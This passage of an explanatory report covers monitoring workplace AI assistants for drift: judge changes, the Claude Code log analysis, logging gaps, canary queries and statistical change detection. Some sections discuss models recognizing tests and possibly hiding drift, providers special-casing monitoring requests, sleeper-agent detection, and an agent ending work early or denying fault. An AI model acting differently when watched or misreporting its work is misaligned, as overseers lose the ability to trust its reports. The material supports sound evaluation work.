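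The judge can also change, since it is a language model with a name, a prompt, default settings and a retirement date. Suppose the judge rates 84% of June's answers as acceptable, the provider retires it, and its successor accepts 77% of September's answers. When Halden has the new judge score the stored June answers, it accepts 78%. The change of judge therefore accounts for six points of the seven-point drop, and the remaining point is well within the noise.

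Halden could do this comparison only because it had kept the June answers and the passages they were based on. A judge called through an alias can change without announcement, so it also makes sense to keep a few hundred answers that people have already scored and run the judge on them every month. Those answers never change, so a shift in their scores larger than the judge's normal variation must come from the judge. Human reviewers need the same check because they can become stricter or more lenient over time. Even an unchanged judge makes mistakes, which affect how large a real change appears.

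### The Claude Code logs

An unusually detailed attempt to find degradation in working logs began in April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. She wrote that the tool could no longer handle complex engineering. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* (2026) quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

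The logs behind the analysis in the issue came from one engineer, Ben Vanik, although TechRadar described the analysis as the company's. Claude Code saves each session as a file on the user's computer, and Vanik had 6,852 of these files from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report from his data, and Vanik published it himself as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The figures don't include the other engineers' experiences, which may be just as real.

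The main measure was how many files the agent read per edit. An agent that reads a file and its neighbors before changing anything is less likely to break code elsewhere. The report divided the data into three main periods, which it labeled good, transition and degraded.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
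| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report blamed shorter reasoning, meaning the text the model produces before it acts. That text disappeared from the logs between March 5 and March 12, so the report estimated its length from the coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in the baseline to about 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

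Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the March change only hid the reasoning from the interface and did not affect it. He suggested that the absence of reasoning from the stored files had probably influenced the analysis. He also named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. On February 9, with Opus 4.6, the model began adjusting the length of its reasoning automatically, and on March 3 the default effort became medium. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power was behind the changes.

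Vanik's own figures support Cherny on the hiding. The estimated length of the reasoning was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all the text was still visible, and about 600 once all of it was hidden. Files read per edit had also fallen well before then, from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week. The report's claim that the regression "correlates precisely" with the hiding is therefore wrong. But Cherny's point about missing text doesn't explain the estimated drop in February, when the text was still visible, and he didn't deny that reasoning had become shorter. Later that month, Anthropic listed the lower default effort as one of three causes of the complaints about Claude Code.

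It is unclear whether the new defaults explain Vanik's case. In the Hacker News thread, he said that he had been running at maximum effort with the adaptive mode off. If that was true of all his sessions, neither default applied to him. The report doesn't give the settings for each session, so readers can't use it to check this. Cherny later examined another user's sessions, used Anthropic's records to rule out the effort setting as the cause, and found that the turns that went wrong contained no reasoning.

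The report's most striking number, 173, is also its weakest. It counts how often a hook, a small program that runs whenever the agent tries to stop working, forced the agent to continue. Vanik wrote the hook to search the agent's last message for phrases like "good stopping point" or "not caused by my changes". The report says it found them 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But Vanik added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the report calls the hook unnecessary in the good period. The hook evidently didn't exist during the baseline, so the zero doesn't show that the phrases were absent then. Vanik could have searched the saved February messages for the same phrases, although a list drawn from March's incidents would still be biased toward March. The total is also uncertain, because the report's breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its breakdown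 by date to 176.

The baseline is also small, covering two weeks and about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the degraded period. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 5.2 within the weeks that the report calls good, so the measure could swing widely without any complaint about quality. Opus 4.6 also arrived during the two baseline weeks, so some of the early sessions probably ran on an older model, and the report doesn't separate them.

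Vanik's way of working also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Different projects need different amounts of reading, and someone who supervises ten agents may write shorter instructions to each. A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested another confound, that the agents had added so much code so fast that the codebase had become hard to work with. The report has no comparison that would rule this out.

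It also reports that his API requests rose 80-fold from February to March, from 1,498 to 119,341, but it lists 5,608 prompts for February. Since a prompt normally triggers at least one request, the February request log must be missing most of its entries, so the 80-fold increase and the cost estimates based on it are unreliable.

Even so, something probably changed. The fall in reading before edits is large, and it coincided with a sixfold rise in interruptions by the user. The logs can't show how much of the change came from Anthropic's updates, the new model or Vanik's new way of working. A record of the model and settings for each session would have narrowed down the cause considerably.

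### Gaps in the record

Vanik had his data in one place, but Halden's is spread across four systems. The assistant's software logs the question and answer, the search index logs the retrieval, the HR database logs the lookup, and the help desk keeps the ticket a technician files after giving up on the assistant. Unless all four save the same request number, nobody can reconstruct what happened or count handovers to a person.

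Audit logs are an imperfect record of an AI tool's behavior because companies build them to establish who had access to what, and because they have gaps. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without creating the usual audit log entry if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but didn't notify its customers. A company that used those entries to count the documents Copilot consulted would have gotten too low a number, and it might have mistaken the increase after the fix for a change in Copilot's behavior.

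Claude Code has had a similar logging gap. A company can install its own rules to block certain actions by the agent, but Anthropic notes that older versions don't record when such a rule refuses a direct tool call. After an upgrade, refusals would appear in the log for the first time, and an analyst who didn't know about the gap could conclude that the agent had started attempting forbidden actions.

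Simple cross-checks find many such gaps. The token counts in Halden's traces should add up to roughly the total on the provider's bill. The numbers of prompts, requests and answers should be in plausible proportion to one another, and Vanik's February figures fail this check. Marking every change in the logging software on the same timeline as changes in the tool also helps.

Companies deliberately create gaps in their logs by deleting old records. Most of Vanik's work in January was missing from his analysis because Claude Code had deleted the old session files, which it does automatically unless the user changes a setting. He had intact logs only from shortly before the decline. Anyone who starts to suspect a tool in April needs the records from January, and by then it is too late to decide to keep them.

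### Prompts as records of employees

When a technician asks an AI tool how many sick days he has left, the log records something about his health. Other employees paste in a complaint about a manager, a customer's address or a draft resignation letter. Fields such as the full text, the time and the user group make a trace useful for diagnosis, but they also make it a record of what a particular person was doing and worrying about at work.

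Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, these traces are personal data whenever they relate to an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for keeping them, has to tell employees that it keeps them, and may collect only what its stated purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The stated purpose also limits later use. If Halden keeps traces to check the assistant's quality, a manager can't simply use them to find out who asks the most basic questions.

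Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in countries such as Germany, may also have a say in logging. German law gives them a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behavior or performance, and the courts apply this to any system suitable for such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Detailed logging with user names would normally qualify. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company's use of ChatGPT. The works council had no veto because employees used their own accounts through a browser, which left the employer with no logs and no way to see what they typed.

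The regulation also allows a company to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, but doesn't give a number of days. This limit conflicts with the need for a baseline. One compromise is to keep the full text for a few months and the counts and scores, without names, for years. Halden could then still see that refusals have doubled since last year. But with the text gone, it couldn't apply a new measure to the old period or have a new judge rescore last year's answers. Keeping a small set of old traces would make some of this possible, but Halden would have to remove the personal details from them.

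Aggregate analysis lets a company study usage without anyone reading individual conversations. In Anthropic's system Clio, a language model summarizes each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic has used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people.

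A company with 3,000 employees has much less data, which makes it harder to keep individuals anonymous. If only four people at Halden's Danish branch ask about warranties, a summary of their questions may identify them. A minimum group size that protects them also hides any fault that affects only them. The model that writes the summaries can also change, and then the groups will shift even if employees ask the same questions. Aggregate analysis is probably better for noticing that a kind of request has become more troublesome than for finding out why. Finding the cause still requires someone to read actual traces under strict access rules.

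Some employees may use a personal account to avoid the logs, particularly for questions about health, pay or a conflict with a manager. It is hard to establish how often logging is the reason, because people also use personal accounts out of habit, to get a better model, or when the company's tool refuses a task. Halden could look for a hint in its own data. If questions about sick leave fell after it announced the logging while questions about pumps stayed level, the announcement would be a likely cause. The missing questions would also distort the quality figures. If the assistant handles sick leave badly, its average score would rise when employees stopped asking it about sick leave.

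## Canary queries: repeating fixed test questions

Log figures can change even when the assistant hasn't, because they depend on what employees happen to ask. A canary query avoids this problem by using a fixed test question, which a program sends to the live tool on a schedule so that the company can compare today's answer with earlier ones. Halden could ask its assistant the same 60 questions with known answers every night.

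Two other practices have similar names. In a canary release, a company gives a change to a few users before everyone else. GitHub, for example, tries out new models for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, by switching some of its own staff to them. That helps with changes the company knows about, whereas canary queries can also catch unannounced changes. A canary string is a marker planted in data to find out whether the data leaks. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes planting such markers in a model's instructions and then asking questions that reveal whether the model has received them.

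### A small set for Halden

The questions should go through the whole assistant, including the system prompt, the document search and the HR lookup, because a test of the model alone would miss an outdated search index. Halden therefore creates a fictional employee in the HR database, a technician at the Danish branch, and sends the questions from that account. Each question starts a new conversation without stored memory, and a label keeps these requests out of the usage statistics. If Halden's software reuses stored answers to repeated questions, the engineers have to switch that off for the canaries so that they don't get last month's answer every night.

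| Type of question | Example | The answer passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One right answer | How long do I have to file expenses for a trip abroad? | It gives 30 days and links to the current travel policy |
| Format rule | List the warranty periods of our pumps in the format the service software reads | The service software can read it and finds every required field |
| Should be refused | What does my colleague Anna earn? | It declines and gives no figure |
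| Should not be refused | What is the pay range for a senior technician? | It gives the range from the published pay scale |
| Task with a tool | How many vacation days do I have left? | The HR lookup ran and the number matches the record |

Each question the assistant should decline needs a similar one it should answer, because an assistant that refused everything would pass every refusal test. The two questions about pay are one such pair.

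In the tool task, the check has to cover the steps as well as the answer. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) studied 35 customer service agents at Yellow.ai, their employer. Before they improved the prompts, 34% of the failures were skipped tool calls, and another 28% were jumps to the final step. An answer can look fine after either mistake. If Halden's assistant skipped the lookup and guessed 25 vacation days, it might be right about many employees. Giving the fictional technician an unusual balance, such as 17.5 days, makes a lucky guess unlikely.

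### Judging the answers

The simplest method is an exact check, in which a program looks for "30 days" in the reply, tries to parse the reply in the required format, or searches the log for the HR lookup. Exact checks take little compute and apply the same standard every night, but they can be too strict or too lenient. A check for "30 days" rejects "thirty days" and accepts "30 days, or 60 if your manager agrees".

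Engineers can find some of these faults by testing the check itself. *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*, from the health-care company Fullscript, describes the tests the company built for coding agents. Fullscript accepts a new test only if it fails on the code as it was before the known repair. Halden could similarly confirm that each check rejects a few wrong answers before relying on it.

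Answers that can be right in many ways, such as the steps for cleaning up a spill, need grading by a person or a judge model. Chaitanya and Gundakaram give their judge a list of specific criteria for each test, and the test passes only if all of them are met. They also tell the judge to count a tool call only if it appears in the log, even if the agent's text suggests it made one. These rules leave the judge less room for interpretation than a request to rate the answer from 1 to 10.

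A third method compares the new answer with stored ones. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used it to look for hidden behavior that an attacker had planted in a model. They stored four normal answers to each of ten simple questions, such as the capital of France. Software turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flagged a new answer if it wasn't similar enough to any of the stored ones. The method doesn't need an answer key, so Halden could use it for drafted emails. It is a poor test of facts, because "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" are very similar sentences, so it is better used to choose which answers a person should read.

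Comparing hashes doesn't work for whole answers. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. An unchanged model often varies its wording, even at temperature 0, so raising an alarm whenever an answer's hash changes would often produce false alarms. If each of Halden's 60 answers had an 80% chance of matching its stored text exactly, all 60 would match on about one night in 650,000. Exact comparison does work for parts of an answer that should never vary, such as the number of days or the address of the linked document.

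The company also has to decide which earlier answers to compare new ones with. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a public project that tests several models six times a day and reports a drop in score only if the score has fallen by at least one point since the previous run. A model that lost a tenth of a point every week would never trigger that warning, though it would eventually trigger a different one when an answer became wrong. Comparing each run with a fixed reference period as well would catch the slow decline earlier.

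### What companies and researchers have tried

GitHub has more than 1,000 technical questions for testing Copilot's chat function, and every day it runs its tests against the models in use. A language model scores the more complex answers, and staff regularly audit the scores. When the results get worse, staff look for the cause and sometimes change a prompt. GitHub doesn't report how often that happens.

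Chaitanya and Gundakaram's system, PRISM, generates tests from a written description of what an agent should do, and the agent's operators then edit the tests. Each test consists of a scripted customer conversation, pass criteria and invented replies from the agent's tools. PRISM reran every test daily for three weeks on 35 agents, which had an average of 52 tests each. Of the 735 runs, one per agent per day, 728 passed completely. The other seven involved four agents, and PRISM repaired their prompts within a day.

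Chaitanya and Gundakaram call this "99% production reliability", but the figure is the share of test runs without a failure, not the share of customers who got good service. It also isn't clear that anything drifted. The 735 runs contained about 38,000 test conversations, so an unchanged system that failed one conversation in 5,500 by chance would have produced about seven failures. They set the temperature to 0, which makes chance failures less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they report no null test. They also can't know how much drift they missed, because the tests were their only way of finding it.

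The tools' replies were invented, so a test gave the agent the same data every day, and the team could check rare situations without touching a customer's account. But PRISM couldn't detect when a real tool broke or returned outdated data. Halden's use of a fictional employee avoids this problem for the HR lookup because the lookup is real. For tasks that change something, such as submitting a vacation request, invented replies are probably better.

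Chishti and colleagues recommend written thresholds and propose enforcing them with a "compatibility gate", which sends a model update for review if any category of risk falls short. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, among other requirements.

Chishti and colleagues tried canary queries by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Results varied more between models on tasks that required a structured format than on authentication and database tasks. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed one the next day. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent change by the provider, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence.

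They acknowledge they set their thresholds by intuition. With so few prompts, even a sensible threshold gives unreliable results. Suppose Halden runs eight questions five times each and requires at least 95% of the 40 answers to be right. If the assistant's true rate is 97%, it will fail the test about 12% of the time. If the true rate has dropped to 92%, it will pass about 37% of the time. Both figures assume the 40 answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question usually aren't, so the real results would be even less reliable.

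According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench, a public 2025 project by Jacob Phillips, tested five models four times a day on standard benchmarks but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That would be a small expense for a company. If Halden asked its 60 questions three times a night, with 5,000 tokens of input and 300 of output each time, it would pay about $3.35 a night at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used. (Their own method, which uses only the probabilities of a single token, costs far less but doesn't show whether the answers got worse.) Halden would spend more on staff time to write the questions and investigate failures.

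### Measuring how small a change the test can detect

None of these projects reports how large a change its tests could have missed. Kaplan, a computer scientist at Stanford, addressed this problem in October 2026 by treating a set of test questions like a laboratory scale, which has to be checked against itself and against known weights. His questions concern a model's disposition, for instance whether it seeks more resources than its task requires, but the statistics apply equally well to questions about travel expenses.

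Kaplan starts from what he calls a stem, a single question that probes one tendency. Another model writes six paraphrases of each stem. Two of his question sets have 30 stems each, one on self-interest and one on accepting human oversight. A third has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate language model sorts the replies into categories, one of which counts as aligned. The score is the percentage of aligned replies, and drift is the change in that score.

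The paraphrases make the result less dependent on one wording, but they aren't independent evidence, because a model that misunderstands one version of a question will often misunderstand the others. Kaplan therefore calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole stems. In his data, treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three.

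As a null test, every model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. Across 40 model versions, the two self-interest results typically differed by about three points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

In the null test, the model that sorted the replies caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, and the tested models' own randomness caused most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore have improved the precision much more than using a better sorting model. Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about three points between servers. If Halden ran a null test within one hour, the test could miss this variation, so spreading it over several days would be safer.

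To check that the test responds to real drift, Kaplan deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. For each version, he replaced a different share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He trained every version the same amount, so only the harmful share could explain a difference between versions. His baseline was a model fine-tuned on correct answers alone, because any fine-tuning can change a model. For example, with reasoning switched off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct medical advice.

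**Minimum detectable drift.** This is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. It equals

(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured change. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. For a 90% chance, the result has to be multiplied by 1.16.

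The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Suppose the changes on Halden's 60 questions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error is then 15/√60, or about 1.9 points, and the minimum detectable drift is about 5.4 points. To detect a drift of 2.7 points, Halden would need 240 questions.

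Kaplan's own results, in percentage points, show how much the precision depends on the model and the questions:

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its results varied little. Llama did so about 63% of the time, and its results varied more. The harmful requests gave the least precise results because there were only 35 of them, without paraphrases. A test of Llama using only that set could show no significant change even if compliance had risen by 15 points.

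Kaplan therefore reports a null result as a bound, such as "any drift is smaller than three points", instead of "no drift". This is probably the most useful habit for a company to copy, because "all canaries stable" means little unless the engineers know whether a ten-point drop would have shown up.

### Drift that appears only with reasoning off

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions with this reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

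| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but its score fell by about 30 points with reasoning off. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2% with reasoning on. In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off partway through, reduced the drop at 75% harmful advice from about 21 points to 5.

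It isn't clear why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, because its written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers.

A canary result therefore applies only to the reasoning setting the company tested. If Halden tests at high effort and later lowers the effort to save money, problems that were there all along could appear in the answers. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. Halden could run the full set at the setting employees use and a smaller set at the lowest setting the provider allows.

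It is unclear how far these results apply to a company's assistant. Kaplan tested only two small open models, and he created the drift deliberately instead of studying real updates by providers. For most doses, he did only one training run. His questions measure disposition, so nobody knows whether reasoning would also hide a growing tendency to misread a travel policy.

### Failures nobody foresaw

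The most obvious objection to canary queries is that engineers can only write questions about failures they can imagine. Providers test their models far more heavily than Halden could, and they have still missed problems that users noticed.

Repeating the same questions more often doesn't help. Suppose a fault affects 2% of requests. If Halden's 60 questions were a random sample of what employees ask, there would be a 70% chance that the fault affected at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). In the other 30% of cases, the set would miss the fault every night. If Halden added 20 new questions from real traffic each week, it would have asked 260 new questions after three months, and the chance that at least one was affected would be over 99%.

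OpenAI has evidence that real traffic makes better test material than invented questions. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a method in which the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has a new model write another, and counts the undesired behaviors in the new replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how well this predicted GPT-5.4's behavior after release. Among behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Deliberately challenging prompts, used as a baseline, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The study concerned safety problems in a product with a huge number of users, so the advantage may be smaller for a company with 3,000 employees.

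New questions have drawbacks too. Somebody at Halden has to find the right answer to each one and remove personal details. If the assistant fails a question the first time it is asked, nobody can tell whether it would have passed in the spring. And if this week's questions are harder than last week's, the score falls even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The usual solution is to use both fixed and rotating questions. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a persistent set of questions and a fresh set. At Halden, the fixed core of 60 would show the trend, and the rotating questions would extend coverage. Halden could keep each rotating question in use for eight weeks and compare any two weeks only on the questions asked in both.

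Canary queries cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. For a rare and expensive mistake, such as a wrong promise about a warranty, checking every live answer would be more useful than a nightly test.

### Questions that go out of date

Halden has to update the answer key when policy changes, as in the earlier example of the shorter filing deadline. One way is to link every question to the document that contains its answer, so that the software marks the question for review whenever someone edits the document. Halden should also record when the answer key changed, or a later reader of the chart may mistake the correction for a change in the assistant.

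It is harder to notice when a question is still correct but no longer typical. After the workshop staff join, a set written for head office would leave half of the assistant's work largely untested. OpenAI raises the same concern about WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People use AI differently than they did a few years ago, so those older conversations may not reveal the failures that occur today. Every few months, Halden could compare the topics in its set with those in its logs and replace a few core questions at a time.

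### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. The newest model in each of the three companies' families did best in its family, so models released since can probably do at least as well.

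*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

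Li and colleagues, however, measured only whether models recognize a test, not whether they act differently because of it. Kaplan looked for signs of that change in behavior. Two judge models rated how much his questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. The model's answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more and no less than its answers to the others. The model mentioned being tested most often when Kaplan put harmful examples into its prompt. It did so on 75% of the questions in that condition, and its answers didn't drift at all. He points out that these results don't rule out a model that hides its drift on purpose.

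An assistant seems unlikely to hide its behavior deliberately on a question about travel expenses, and the known cases of hiding concern safety tests. A more ordinary problem is that engineers write neater questions than employees do. An engineer might write "How long do I have to file expenses for a trip abroad?" while a technician might type "expenses sweden deadline??" An assistant could get worse at the second kind of question and stay perfect on the first. Using employees' real wording solves this and makes the canaries harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that replayed conversations looked much more like real use to the models than traditional evaluations did.

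Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also identify monitoring requests, such as canaries, and keep its answers consistent only for those. They consider this risky for the provider, because discovery would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. It would also be difficult in Halden's case, since the canaries reach the provider with the same system prompt and the same kind of retrieved passages as every other request.

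### Passing the test without fixing the tool

A team that has to keep the canaries passing may start fixing individual test answers instead of the assistant. Suppose the expenses question fails because the document search has stopped finding the travel policy. An engineer in a hurry adds "The deadline for foreign expenses is 30 days" to the system prompt. The test passes the next night, but the assistant still can't answer other questions about the travel policy, and the new line will be wrong when the deadline changes.

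PRISM, which repairs an agent's prompt automatically, carries a version of this risk. When a test fails, a language model rewrites 20 to 50 lines of the prompt and the tests run again, until they all pass. The operator reviews the new prompt before it goes live. Chaitanya and Gundakaram found that rewriting the whole prompt often broke tests that had passed before, so they restricted each repair to the sections that had caused the failure. They report no results on questions that the repair process hadn't seen, so it is unknown whether the agents improved in general or only on their own tests.

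To check whether the engineers who edit the prompt have been fixing individual answers, Halden could keep some of its test questions secret from them. Someone outside the team, perhaps in the HR or service department, would hold these questions and report only the score for each topic. If the assistant passed 98% of the visible questions and 85% of equally difficult hidden ones, the team would have reason to suspect that it had been fixing individual answers. When the engineers need to see a hidden question to repair a fault, that question has to move to the visible set and a new one has to replace it.

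## Detecting a changed model and tracing the cause

Canary queries show whether the assistant's answers have become worse, but they need an answer key and don't show whether the provider has changed the model. To check for a change, Halden's engineers can use prompts that have no right answer, such as the start of a random paragraph, and collect replies in the spring and again in the fall. Even an unchanged model varies its replies, so the engineers have to compare the two collections, rather than single replies, and work out whether both could have come from the same model.

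P is the probability distribution of the model's replies in the spring, and Q is the distribution in the fall. The hypothesis to test is P = Q. The test measures the difference between samples of replies from the two seasons and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if P and Q were equal. Engineers treat the model as changed if the p-value is below a threshold they chose in advance, often 5%. The same test can compare two providers that offer the same model.

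### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that needs only the text of the replies. They took 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia and had each model continue them for up to 50 tokens, about ten times per excerpt. For any two replies to the same excerpt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, combines these similarities:

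MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here k is the similarity of two replies, p and p′ are spring replies, q and q′ are fall replies, and E is the average. If nothing has changed, a spring reply resembles a fall reply as much as it resembles another spring reply, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose replies from the same season match at 30% of positions, but replies from different seasons match at 24%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12.

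To test whether chance alone could explain an MMD of 0.12, the engineers can use a permutation test. They pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD of 0.12 or more.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered copies of five models whose weights are publicly available. Some copies had hidden watermarks in their output, and others were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. The test's median detection rate was 77.4%, but it was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap for a different model, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

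In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four Llama models at nine providers. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine providers disclosed optimizations that could change the output. One of the two was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

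The choice of k determines what counts as a change. If k compared only whether two replies were correct, the test would detect changes in accuracy but not in style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a score based on a model's exact probabilities raised an alarm in every session run at a different temperature. It concluded that such scores test the exact serving configuration, while scores from a trained classifier test which model is answering.

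### Log probability tracking

A reply shows only which token the random draw picked, not how likely that token was. If the probability of one token fell from 61% to 55%, Halden would need about 1,000 replies from each period to detect the fall reliably by counting. Some providers also return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the most likely tokens, which reveal the same shift in a few requests. Chauvin and colleagues based their method on these values:

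1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output.
2. Record the logprobs of the top candidates for that token, between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider.
3. Repeat this in both periods, because logprobs fluctuate slightly between identical requests. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest value in that response.
4. Average the logprobs of each token within each period.
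5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is S.
6. Calculate the p-value with a permutation test.

Written as a formula, with n tokens and a(i) as the average logprob of token i in the first or second period, the statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Suppose the response to "x" can begin with "It" or "Hello", and Halden sends four requests in each period.

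| Request | "It", spring | "Hello", spring | "It", fall | "Hello", fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.16 | −0.62 | −1.04 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.24 | −0.58 | −0.96 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "It" and 0.20 for "Hello", so S is 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give 0.15, because every other division mixes spring and fall responses, which brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 3%, and Halden would conclude that the model or the way the provider serves it has changed. The probability of "It" fell from 61% to 55%, which is too small a change for employees to notice.

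To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 examples and deleted weights or added random noise in others. They rated each detection method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for a company that sends every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

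| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking is clearly cheaper, but its accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944). Model equality testing did poorly partly because the benchmark consists largely of very small changes. When the researchers deleted weights at random or by size, log probability tracking reliably detected the loss of 0.1% of them, while model equality testing did so only when about half were gone. A company concerned mainly about a swapped model may have little use for that extra sensitivity.

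### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes and roughly three quarters of the observation time, so they changed more often than closed models, but by less than the raw count suggests.

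None of the 37 changes was on OpenAI's own endpoints. At the average rate, those 19 endpoints would have had about six changes, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the study covered only models that return logprobs. It also flagged GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a company that uses an OpenAI model through a cloud host can't assume the model will be as stable as it is for OpenAI's direct customers.

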